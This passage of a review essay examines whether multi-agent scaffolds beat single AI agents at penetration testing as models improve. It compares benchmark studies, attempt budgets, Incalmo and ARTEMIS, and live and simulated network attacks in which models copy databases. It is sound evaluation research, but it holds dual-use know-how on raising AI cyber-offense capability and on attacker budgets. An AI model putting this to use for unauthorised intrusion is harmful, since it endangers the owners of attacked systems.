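Deng and colleagues use "best of three" differently. They report the trial with the highest total instead of combining successes from all three trials, which raises the score less. PentestAgent's best trial with GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning scored 61%, and its average was 59%. If every system's score rose by a similar amount, the lead of one over another would stay mostly the same. However, the paper is not entirely clear about which scores it reports. The caption of its later results table describes them as means, while the text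 describes the 61% as a best score.

### Memorised solutions

Newer models may have been trained on more published solutions, which could also make the team's lead appear to shrink. Suppose a team leads by 10 points on unfamiliar tasks, but both systems solve every task whose solution the model has memorised. If the model has memorised 10% of the tasks, the team's overall lead is 9 points. If a later model has memorised 40%, the overall lead is 6 points, although the team still leads by 10 points on unfamiliar tasks.

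The 13 practice machines may have this problem because their solutions are public. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity may inflate the absolute scores, but argue that their planning and memory components address difficulties unrelated to knowing particular vulnerabilities. This argument is only partly convincing, because a published solution also lists the steps in order, so a model that remembers one has less need for a planner.

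Planting a new flag for each run, as Dhakal and colleagues did on XBOW, stops a model from succeeding with a memorised flag, but the model can still have memorised the steps for reaching it. Newly built targets reduce that risk, provided that every model and scaffold attempts them before anyone publishes a solution.

### When the model and the scaffold change together

*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman et al., 2026) compared two generations of PentestGPT. In the older system, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 proposed commands and a human operator ran them without changing the plan. The newer system ran Claude Opus 4.8 autonomously, with one instance choosing tasks and another carrying them out.

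Both systems attacked three public practice machines. The older system solved the easiest, Metasploitable 2, in all five trials. It failed its one trial on Bob, where it completed 7 of 14 sub-tasks, and both trials on Tr0ll, where it completed 9 and 7 of 14. The newer system solved each machine in all three of its baseline trials.

This is a large improvement, but the study can't show what caused it. Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge that the model, the framework, the degree of autonomy and the memory system all changed at once. Separating the model's contribution would require testing Opus in the older system or Kimi in the newer one. The researchers also warn that both models may have been exposed to published solutions to the machines.

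The comparison provides even less evidence about the multi-agent advantage, because both generations divide the work among several model sessions. An ordinary single agent with Opus 4.8 might also have solved all three machines. If so, the multi-agent team would have had no lead in success rate, however much it improved on the older system.

In a more controlled experiment, Lovelace and colleagues gave the newer system an additional record of what it had already explored and changed nothing else. The system already solved every machine without the record, so its success rate couldn't improve. On Tr0ll, it needed an average of 6.3 planning decisions with the record and 9.0 without it. Preventing forgetting can't explain this difference, because according to the logs the planner never repeated an identical exploration task in either condition. Runs can also vary widely by chance. The three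 runs on Bob without the record cost between $1.84 and $10.28.

They then tried a longer target, a HackTheBox machine called Enigma, using Claude Opus 5 without the additional record. None of the three runs gained any access to the machine. The planner kept splitting its investigation of the same two exposed services into smaller tasks. The final records of two runs contain no attempted attack, although restoring one of the three runs after a crash had erased a task to attempt one. Enigma is long enough to expose planning problems, but if every scaffold fails on it, success rates can't show which one is better. A useful test needs targets between these extremes, or a reliable way to score partial progress.

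Lovelace and colleagues propose that future work run at least two models through the same autonomous framework, which would separate the effect of the model from that of the framework. Measuring whether the multi-agent advantage shrinks would also require running those models as single agents.

### Crossing every model with every scaffold

The question therefore needs a crossed design, in which researchers run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. They can then describe the log-odds of success as a sum of four effects:

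log-odds = task + model + scaffold + model × scaffold.

The first three terms account for task difficulty, model strength and scaffold quality. The last term, the interaction, captures whether a scaffold helps some models more than others. With two models and two scaffolds, one can estimate it by dividing the team's odds ratio with the stronger model by its odds ratio with the weaker one. A result below 1 means the advantage has shrunk on this scale.

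For VulnBot, the result is 1.23 / 1.64 = 0.75, with an unpaired 95% interval from about 0.3 to 1.7. For PentestAgent, it is 1.09, with an interval from about 0.5 to 2.4. The first estimate is below 1 and the second is above 1, but both intervals include 1.

Deng and colleagues tested five systems with each of four models, but the systems have different tools and only one of them is an autonomous single agent. The PentestGPT developers later compared a pipeline with a single coding agent, using the same prompt content for both and running both with four models, but on only ten challenges. Kim and colleagues came closest to the ideal, with matched tools and prompts, nine models and five structures, but none of their task sets focused on hacking.

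Finding that a scaffold's effect differs between models (an interaction) doesn't prove that stronger models benefit less. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found overwhelming evidence that scaffolds affect models' scores on safety tests differently. One scaffold, which splits the input into pieces and combines the results, lowered Opus 4.6's score on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Such differences may reflect how a model was trained more than how capable it is. To find a trend, researchers need to test several models of different strengths, preferably including successive models from the same company.

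Researchers should also rank the models by something other than the single agent's score on the same runs. The team's advantage is measured against that score, so a lucky run by the single agent makes the model look stronger and the advantage look smaller. Across many models, chance alone can therefore make the advantage appear to shrink as models improve. The separate index of model ability that Kim and colleagues used to choose their models avoids this problem.

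For the advantage to shrink, the multi-agent team must also have outperformed the single agent at first. In Yang and Shi's customer-service tests, the team beat the single agent only once, after the researchers switched to a different customer simulator, so the results can't show a once-useful team becoming unnecessary.

Finally, a test needs several teams and several single agents, because adding tasks can't make up for testing too few scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine test sets from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. None were about hacking, and most had only two or three scaffolds. The paper estimated how reliably each set ranks the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that even unlimited similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10, because much of the uncertainty came from models responding differently to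 different scaffolds. Ten thousand more web challenges would precisely measure the lead of VulnBot, a team, over AutoPT, a single agent, but they wouldn't show whether other teams keep their lead over other single agents.

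## Whether teams win only because they spend more

A crossed design can show whether a team's lead changes from one model to the next, but not why the team leads. A team of three agents makes roughly three times as many model calls as one agent, and extra spending helps a single agent too. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security agents achieve for their cost, found that success on Cybench rose steadily with an agent's budget for each challenge. A team might therefore win only because of its larger budget, even if dividing the work doesn't help.

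### What extra attempts add

The simplest way to spend more is to try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.4, three attempts raise the chance of success from 40% to 78% without any teamwork.

A "team" that amounted to three independent attempts would seem to have an advantage that shrinks as models improve. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the team's lead over one attempt is 1 − (1 − p)³ − p, which peaks at 38 percentage points when p is about 0.42 and falls to 10 points at p = 0.9.

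The formula overstates the gain from extra attempts when it is applied to the average score on a test set, because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its average is 30%, so the formula predicts 66% within three attempts. The true figure is 47%, because extra attempts don't help on the half it can't solve.

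The correct method, which *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out, is to apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results:

success within k attempts = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ,

where pᵢ is the chance of solving task i in one attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports the same pattern in real tests. On any one problem, success approached 100% exponentially fast as attempts increased, but the average over all problems approached it much more slowly, because a few problems had a tiny chance of success per attempt.

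Repeated attempts can still raise a model's success rate a lot. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave one model up to 250 attempts at each task in a set of software repairs. The share it solved rose from 15.9% to 56%, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt result at the time. If all the repairs had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 82% of them.

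A fair test of a team therefore needs a single-agent baseline with a similar budget. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, researchers can credit a gain to communication only after comparing the team with non-communicating agents that used at least as many resources. Finding non-communicating agents that did at least as well with no more resources is enough to rule out a gain.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this reasoning to nine published studies, none of them about hacking. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single answer from one model, the lead disappeared when the single model could give several answers. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote among five separate answers was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate appeared to help only because it had been compared with a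 single answer.

The vote was also much cheaper than the debate. If K agents debate for T rounds and read each other's last answers before each new round, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts, where r is the part of an attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that comes to 20 attempts. The vote used five.

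### Five structures on the same 20 targets

David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, compared five agent structures on hacking tasks while keeping the prompts, tools and limits per run the same. They built 20 small targets, each with one known vulnerability. Ten were web services and ten were compiled programs that accept network connections. They ran each structure with each of three models on every target, once with the target's source code and once without, for a total of 600 runs. A run succeeded if the agent named the right kind of vulnerability and demonstrated it. Ordinary software checked both, without using a language model.

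The five structures worked as follows:

- The single agent listed the vulnerabilities it suspected and tested them in order until one worked.
- Three independent workers each did the same without communicating, and the scaffold kept the best result.
- Three voting agents each nominated one vulnerability. The scaffold tested the winner and, if that failed, the runner-up.
- A central planner made an ordered list, but a specialist agent tested only the first item.
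- A hybrid had two branches, one of which tested the planner's first choice and the other an alternative.

The costs per run in the table are calculated from the reported cost per success.

| Structure | All runs | With source code | Without source code | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.8% | 68.3% | 33.3% | $0.029 | $0.058 |
| Independent workers | 64.2% | 75.0% | 53.3% | $0.092 | $0.143 |
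| Voting agents | 45.8% | 66.7% | 25.0% | $0.097 | $0.212 |
| Central planner | 36.7% | 53.3% | 20.0% | $0.042 | $0.115 |
| Hybrid | 51.7% | 71.7% | 31.7% | $0.080 | $0.155 |

David and Gervais class the independent workers as a multi-agent system, but the workers did not collaborate. They cost about three times as much as the single agent, and running the single agent three times could produce the same result. The 16 extra successes cost about $0.47 each, eight times the single agent's average. Part of CTFSOLVER's lead may also come from extra attempts, since Peng and colleagues describe its parallel solvers as close to independent single agents.

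Comparing the three voting agents with the three independent workers is close to an equal-budget test of coordination. The two teams cost about the same per run, but the voting team's success rate was 18 percentage points lower, probably because voting reduced the number of ideas tested. Each independent worker could test its whole list of suspected vulnerabilities, while the voting team tested at most two, so a correct suspicion that only one agent held could lose the vote and go untested.

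The central planner scored low for a similar reason. If its first guess was wrong, the run failed, even if the right answer was second on its list. The hybrid, which tested two guesses, scored 15 points higher than the planner. It had one more success than the single agent in 120 runs, at 2.7 times the cost. The planner's result is therefore evidence against allowing only one guess, but weak evidence about hierarchy in general. David and Gervais did not test a planner that could work through its whole list.

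The results without source code show how far real attempts can be from independent. The single agent succeeded in 33.3% of these runs. Three independent attempts with that chance of success would give

1 − (1 − 0.333)³ ≈ 70%,

but the three workers reached only 53.3%, because the same targets tended to defeat all of them. Seven of the 20 targets, all of them compiled programs, defeated every structure with every model when the source code was hidden. On the other 13, the single agent's success rate was 51%. Applying the formula to those 13 alone predicts success on 88% of them, or 57% of all 20, which is close to what the workers achieved.

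With source code, the formula predicts 97%, but the workers reached 75%. Four compiled programs account for most of the gap. In 49 of 60 runs on these four, the agents named the right kind of vulnerability, but they never demonstrated it, and more attempts of the same kind can't fix that.

Extra attempts helped more when the task was harder. Without source code, the workers led the single agent by 20 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 33), compared with 7 points (0 to 15) with it. The odds ratio was also higher without source code, at 2.3 against 1.4. The lead might also shrink as models improve, but this study can't show whether it does, because its three models were about equally strong. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 47.5% of its runs, GPT-5.2 in 50.0% and Kimi K2 in 52.0%.

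The models differed much more in price. A success cost $0.258 with GPT-5.2 and $0.047 with Kimi K2, a larger ratio than the one between the most expensive and cheapest structures. Each target was only 15 to 44 lines of code, so no agent had to manage a long record. Helping with long records is supposed to be the main benefit of planners and sub-agents, so they had little chance to show it.

### Four scaffolds and a shared record

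Identical agents are likely to have the same blind spots, but agents in different scaffolds might fail on different tasks. A shared record might also let one agent build on what another has found. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) tested both ideas at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*.

The study tested one model, the company's alias2-mini, in four scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. Two were the general-purpose coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The third, CAI, is a security framework with restricted tools and a $10 limit per run. The fourth, GCAI, is a small scaffold that a language model wrote and revised.

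Each scaffold first ran alone, once per challenge. All four then attacked separate copies of each challenge at the same time, and the run ended when any of them found the flag. In a final round, they also shared a file for their findings, and the software between the scaffolds and the model sent some of them reminders to use it.

| Setup | Solved (of 33) | Cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 | 26.8 |
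| Codex | 15 | $1,713 | 18.4 |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 | 30.4 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 | 15.9 |
| All four in parallel | 17 | $7,322 | 24.0 |
| All four with a shared record | 19 | $5,480 | 20.2 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasise that the shared-record system solved four more challenges than Claude Code at a similar cost. But Codex solved as many as Claude Code for a third of the money, so $5,480 would cover three Codex runs on every challenge, with $341 left. Repeated Codex runs are the most important missing control, because without them the experiment can't show that a mixed team is a better use of the money than repeated attempts by one good agent. Going by their separate results, even running Codex once and then CAI would have solved 16 challenges for $2,440.

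In earlier company tests, alias2-mini solved 16 of the same 33 challenges within three attempts. This suggests that repeated attempts add little with this model, which favours the mixed team. However, those tests had different limits, including a cap of $40 per challenge, whereas in the new experiment Codex spent an average of $52 per challenge and the shared-record system spent $166.

The effect of sharing is easier to isolate, because the setups in the last two rows of the table use the same four scaffolds. Their results differ by only two challenges, and each setup was run once. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list five challenges that the system solved only with the shared record. CAI solved three of the five, each in under five minutes, and it never read or wrote the record, so sharing can't explain those three.

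Since there were five gains and a net increase of two, there must have been three losses, although the paper names only one. If sharing made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to three would occur 73% of the time.

The shared-record system was also $1,842 cheaper than the four scaffolds without communication. Some of this saving probably came from solving more challenges, because a run stopped at the first flag. Without communication, solved challenges took 5.7 minutes on average and unsolved ones took 83.8 minutes.

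The paper has other weaknesses. An appendix table lists 17 to 20 solved challenges for each of the four scaffolds and 29 for all four together, at much lower cost. These figures contradict the main results, which match the paper's list of outcomes for each challenge. Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it develops the model, CAI, and the system that combines the scaffolds.

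Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues avoided using a frontier model (one of the most capable available), partly because it would solve nearly all the easier challenges, reducing the differences between scaffolds, and partly because they wanted a model that customers could run on their own machines. They accept that a frontier model might even out the differences, but expect a mix of scaffolds to matter more on harder tests. They used only one model, so their experiment can't test either prediction.

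### Equal budgets outside hacking

The most careful equal-budget comparisons come from outside hacking. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team, using four models and two sets of questions that require linking several facts. Both sides had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning before it answers. The table shows average accuracy, with the best team chosen separately for each limit.

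| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Planner with workers in sequence | Best of the five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

Teams won only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. This was despite a limit that favored teams by not counting the tokens agents used to read each other's messages. But the single agent's lead over the best team fell from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 at 10,000. By then the single agent had almost stopped improving, while some teams, such as two debating agents, were still catching up. A team may therefore be a reasonable use of any budget that a single agent can no longer use well.

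Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

which means that the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the text they came from. The argument assumes that the single agent can use its whole context perfectly, and real models can't.

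Tran and Kiela tested how much this matters by damaging the context, using one open model and a limit of 1,000 tokens. The single agent stayed ahead when they hid 30% of the context's tokens or replaced them with random ones, but the planner with workers did better at 70%. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent led throughout.

Irrelevant text is probably closer to what fills a hacking agent's record, so clutter alone may not be enough to make a team worthwhile. But a few extra sentences are much less text than the output of forty commands, and Deng and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply once real tool output filled more than 40% of the context window.

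Tran and Kiela also ran several versions of Gemini without a limit on thinking. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, newer versions improved both the single agent and the team, a planner with workers. The single agent remained equal or slightly ahead, so the team had no advantage that could shrink.

In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026) asked whether one agent could match a team for less money. They had a single model play all of a team's roles in turn within one conversation. If every role uses the same model and sees the same history, this should give the same results as separate agents. It can also be cheaper, because the model doesn't have to process the shared history again for each role.

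With GPT-4o mini, the single agent matched or slightly beat one automatically designed team on all six main test sets, at the same or lower cost. When it took on another team's roles, it scored 3.7 points lower on one set of questions but cost 63% less. The savings are estimates that assume ideal reuse of earlier computation. The equivalence between a single agent and a team also doesn't fully apply to hacking teams that start sub-agents with an empty memory, because those agents don't see the same history.

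Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) found a similar tie in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*. They used the same number of model calls to tune the prompts of a single agent and a three-role team. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, although the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task in the final test. The result comes from one small model, so it adds only a little support.

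### What an attacker can afford

An equal-budget comparison is the right way to find out whether a team's structure causes its success. It is less suitable for judging danger, because an attacker can spend more on a team than on a single agent. David and Gervais's three workers cost about nine cents per run, and going from three cents to nine wouldn't deter anyone attacking a valuable target.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) treats the attacker's computing budget as part of the risk and looks for the most effective setup for each budget. In its tests on InterCode-CTF, even small budgets improved an agent's results substantially. On this view, a team of agents that succeeds more often makes a model more dangerous, even if the entire gain comes from using more compute.

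However, an attacker with more money can pay for more attempts by a single agent. Suppose one attempt solves 40% of a set of tasks, and repeated attempts level off at 55% because the agent fails the remaining tasks every time. Testing a team would then reveal a danger that repeated single-agent attempts miss if the team solved 65% of the tasks, but not if it solved 55% for the price of three attempts. A comparison of risk should therefore use the best results each design can reach at budgets an attacker might plausibly have.

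Repeating the same attempt may also be a poor use of a single agent's budget. *Dynamic Risk Assessments* found that improving the agent's prompt over successive rounds was more effective than running the same agent repeatedly. This improvement required no division of labour, so a test that only repeats identical attempts would have underestimated what a single agent could do.

On a real system, an attacker who can afford a second attempt may not get one, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders or change the target. In most tests, by contrast, each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the target. When an attacker has only one try, success on that try matters more than cost. In Bouchari and colleagues' tests with GPT-5, the full team succeeded more often than the single agent per run, but not when each had three tries. If that difference holds on real systems, an attacker with only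 one chance would have a reason to use the team.

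## Whether long attacks on networks still need a team

Most of the tests described so far used a single web application or a puzzle. A company network has many more machines to examine, and an agent must remember what it finds for longer. Peng and colleagues point out that the attacker usually can't reach the inner machines directly, and must first take over an outer one and continue from there. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the UK AI Security Institute builds its test networks, adds that an agent must be able to backtrack and to notice when a weakness found in one part of the network also exists in another.

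An agent that does well on puzzles may therefore do badly on a network, and a team of agents may be useful on a network even if it adds nothing on puzzles. Few tests can settle this. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a system that plans attacks for defence exercises, identified only one existing test set with several machines, and it wasn't yet public.

### Breadth and length

Breadth is how much an attacker could examine at the same time, and length is how many steps have to follow one another. Suppose that all the work in an attack would take one agent W hours, and that the longest chain of dependent steps takes D hours. Then k agents working in parallel need at least

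max(W / k, D)

hours. If an agent has to check forty machines and each takes 15 minutes, one agent needs ten hours and five agents need two. But if the attack consists of ten one-hour steps, each of which needs the result of the last, it takes ten hours however many agents there are.

Parallel work can't shorten a long chain, but dividing the chain can still make it easier to remember and cheaper to run. An agent that rereads its whole record before each step reads one unit of text at the first step, two at the second, and so on, which over n steps adds up to

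1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2.

If each step adds one unit to the record and an agent rereads the whole record at every step, a single agent reads 80,200 units over 400 steps. Four sub-agents that work one after another for 100 steps each read a total of 20,200 units, plus the reports they pass on. A single agent that condenses its record every 100 steps would save about as much, so the saving comes from managing memory, which doesn't require a team.

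Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, measured the effects of breadth and length separately. They linked publicly known vulnerabilities into 287 attack chains, each with three machines that an agent had to take over in order. They placed each chain in four networks of different sizes, from about 7 to about 50 visible machines. Four models each attempted all 1,148 resulting ranges once, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. In the main test, the instructions named the vulnerable services and supplied any required passwords. The table gives success rates in percent.

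| Model | First machine | All three machines | Smallest networks | Largest networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8 | 55.7 | 60.8 | 50.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8 | 36.2 | 40.9 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3 | 23.5 | 29.0 | 19.2 |

The models' scores fell by 18 to 22 points when they went from one machine to three, and by about 10 points when the network was made seven times larger. But in the largest networks, the agents made 51% to 74% more tool calls and took 71% to 84% longer. GLM-5.2's median run there lasted the full 60 minutes allowed, so some runs probably failed because they ran out of time. A team that examined several machines at once might have avoided that.

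The chains were too short to show much about the agent's memory. Of Kimi K3's runs that took the first machine, 87% also took the second, and 87% of those took the third. If the agent had been losing track of its findings, the second figure would probably be lower. However, the runs that took the second machine were probably on easier chains, which could hide a small decline.

Knowing where to look mattered most. With only an entry address and a goal, Kimi K3 completed 15.4% of the ranges. A map of the network raised this to 20.1%, and a list of the vulnerable services, their weaknesses and the passwords raised it to 55.7%. Part of the last gain may come from the model's familiarity with the named vulnerabilities. Agents can divide the search for weaknesses more easily than any other part of an attack, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether a team would search better.

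### High-level actions for weaker models

The most direct comparison across model generations involves Incalmo, a scaffold from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) first studied why models with an ordinary command line failed to attack networks. Depending on the model, 47% to 90% of the agent's actions were irrelevant to a successful attack, and 6% to 41% were relevant but carried out incorrectly. The context also filled up with detail, as in one run where 108 commands left about 158,000 characters, more than 30,000 of them from a single command that listed file paths.

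In Incalmo, the model chooses among five high-level actions, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, instead of writing commands. A helper agent carries out each action. A database stores what the helpers find, and a second service determines which machines the attacker could reach next. The model can query both, so it doesn't have to keep everything in its context.

Singer and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, running five trials of up to 75 minutes on each. A system succeeded on a network if it obtained at least one of the network's important files or machines in at least one trial. With Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, including 28 where it succeeded in all five trials. The same model succeeded on 3 networks when it instead had a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help.

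This very large difference isn't a multi-agent advantage in the usual sense, because Incalmo's standard helpers are ordinary programs and only one language model takes part. Singer and colleagues also tested a version closer to a real team, replacing all five helpers with agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, and it failed on all three networks they tried. Replacing only one helper at a time often worked. Sonnet 4 gave similar results. Each model-based helper could take only ten turns per task, which may have been too few.

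The benefit came mostly from the high-level actions. Singer and colleagues also built a version that kept the database but replaced the five high-level actions with 19 smaller, ready-made ones. With that version, all ten models failed on all ten networks. A version that kept the high-level actions but removed the model's access to the database and planning service did better, though it still succeeded on one to five fewer networks than full Incalmo. The choice of model mattered less, as each of the ten models succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks with full Incalmo.

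Incalmo was also fairly well matched to its test. Anthropic acknowledged in its account of an earlier version that the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that attacks on real networks would require new tools.

### The same network with a newer model

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could now complete attacks on some of these networks with standard, publicly available security tools. Schneier (2026) quoted the finding in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* as a sign of how quickly attacks were becoming automatic. The network in that finding simulates the 2017 data breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, and has 48 databases to steal from.

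Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 3.5 stage by stage. The table combines those results with Singer and colleagues' results for Sonnet 4 on their version of the same network.

| Model | With standard tools | With Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Gave up without finding the target machines | Copied all 48 databases |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Copied one file | Copied all 48 databases |
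| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, copying at least two database files | Not included in the comparison |

We can't tell whether Incalmo's advantage has shrunk without Sonnet 4.5's result with the scaffold, which is missing. If the model succeeded in all five trials with Incalmo, the scaffold would still add 60 percentage points on this network, but if it succeeded in only two, the scaffold would add nothing.

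The improvement without Incalmo is also less dramatic than a change from complete failure to success. Sonnet 4 had already copied one file, which was enough to count as a success under Singer and colleagues' rule. Two successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. In the run that Anthropic describes, the success with standard tools also involved far less than the older model had achieved with Incalmo. On five of the nine networks that Anthropic tested, Sonnet 4.5 could not make meaningful progress without Incalmo.

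Still, the direction of change is clear, and the transcripts help explain it. Sonnet 3.5 could plan the attack when Incalmo handled the details, but without Incalmo it explored its own machine, decided that its environment was too restricted and stopped. Sonnet 4.5 immediately recognised the weakness in the outer web server and wrote the necessary code from memory. Anthropic concludes that the older model had the strategy but lacked the technical knowledge. Incalmo had supplied that knowledge, so this part of its value should fall as models learn more. Its database of findings addresses a different problem, and the comparison doesn't test whether Sonnet 4.5 would still benefit from the database.

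Better technical knowledge could also make real teams more useful. The model-based helpers in Singer and colleagues' experiment failed at tasks that Sonnet 4.5 can sometimes do, so a team of Sonnet 4.5 agents might succeed where a team of Sonnet 3.5 agents could not.

A more recent paper on the GOAD network comes closer to filling in the missing entry, and it covers newer models. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) compares nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra, with and without a structured scaffold called NeuroSploit. It reports that the models covered less of the network and worked less safely without the scaffold. But NeuroSploit combines orchestration with safety rules and a library of agents specialised in Windows networks. As with Incalmo, the gap could come from the knowledge built into the scaffold as much as from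 how it divides the work.

### A live network with 8,000 machines

The best evidence that teams help with breadth comes from a test on a real network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, done with permission, of a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. The participants were ten security professionals, who each had up to ten hours of active work, several existing agents, and ARTEMIS, a multi-agent scaffold that the researchers had built.

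ARTEMIS has a supervisor that keeps a task list and notes. When a scan turns up something interesting, the supervisor starts a sub-agent with instructions written for investigating it, then continues its own work. Up to eight sub-agents ran at once, though the average was 2.8. A separate module checks each reported vulnerability before submission. ARTEMIS also divides long runs into sessions. At the end of each session, it summarises its progress, clears its context and resumes.

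Every valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity. The table shows GPT-5's results in five scaffolds. The numbers of valid findings are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Scaffold | Valid findings | Score | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | Scored after 10 of its 16 hours |
| Codex | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | Stopped in under 20 minutes |
| CyAgent | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | Stopped in just under 2 hours |
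| Incalmo | 0 | None | Stalled while exploring the network |
| MAPTA | 0 | None | Refused the task |

GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two in Codex, and none in CyAgent, the single agent from the Cybench study. But on the Cybench puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that appears to be one challenge out of 37. Lin and colleagues attribute this difference to chance. They had expected little gain on such puzzles because ARTEMIS adds planning and organisation but no security knowledge.

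The same scaffold and model that gained almost nothing on puzzles scored nearly three times as much as CyAgent on a network with thousands of machines, as one would expect if teams help mainly with breadth. ARTEMIS could also start a sub-agent on a new lead immediately, which prevented a mistake that people made. One professional noticed a vulnerable server that others reported, but never returned to it.

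However, the multi-agent scaffold led Codex, the better of the two working single agents, by 14.6 points and two valid findings. A critical vulnerability earns 8 points for severity alone, plus points for difficulty, so one or two more discoveries could have closed the gap. Each GPT-5 scaffold ran once, and Lin and colleagues say their samples were too small for statistical tests.

Codex and ARTEMIS differ even more in running time. Codex treated the task as complete and stopped in under 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS worked for ten hours. In that time, someone could have run Codex thirty times in a row, giving each run the notes from earlier ones. ARTEMIS kept going because of its task list and sessions, which a single agent could also use. To find out what the sub-agents added, researchers would have to run ARTEMIS with only one agent for the same time and at the same cost. Lin and colleagues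 leave such comparisons of structure to future work.

The failures of the other two scaffolds show that having several agents isn't enough. MAPTA divides the work among agents, as ARTEMIS does, but GPT-5 refused to start when given MAPTA's prompts. Incalmo had succeeded on 37 of its developers' 40 small simulated networks, but it found nothing on this large and messy one. Lin and colleagues blame Incalmo's rigid order of tasks.

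A second version of ARTEMIS scored 95.2 and came second overall, behind a professional. Its supervisor alternated among five models from three companies, and its sub-agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 scored only 23.6 in CyAgent, but the two scores come from different sets of models, because stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 helped to supervise the ARTEMIS team. Changing the models in ARTEMIS made a difference of 42 points, more than the 34 between GPT-5's best and worst scores across the scaffolds that produced any findings.

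Exploring widely also had a drawback. ARTEMIS tended to report a finding as soon as it had one, while the best professionals used their findings to get further into the network. On one system, ARTEMIS submitted minor faults and moved on, missing a serious weakness that 80% of the professionals found. Lin and colleagues later gave it hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. It could evidently carry out these attacks but hadn't recognised the opportunities.

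The scoring also favoured a broad search, because each finding earned points separately and an agent could do well without connecting any of them. In an attack aimed at one particular file, finding many unrelated vulnerabilities doesn't help.

### The 32-step range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built ranges in which only such a connected attack succeeds. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. The network is small and undefended, so the range tests an agent's ability to carry out a long attack much more than a broad one.

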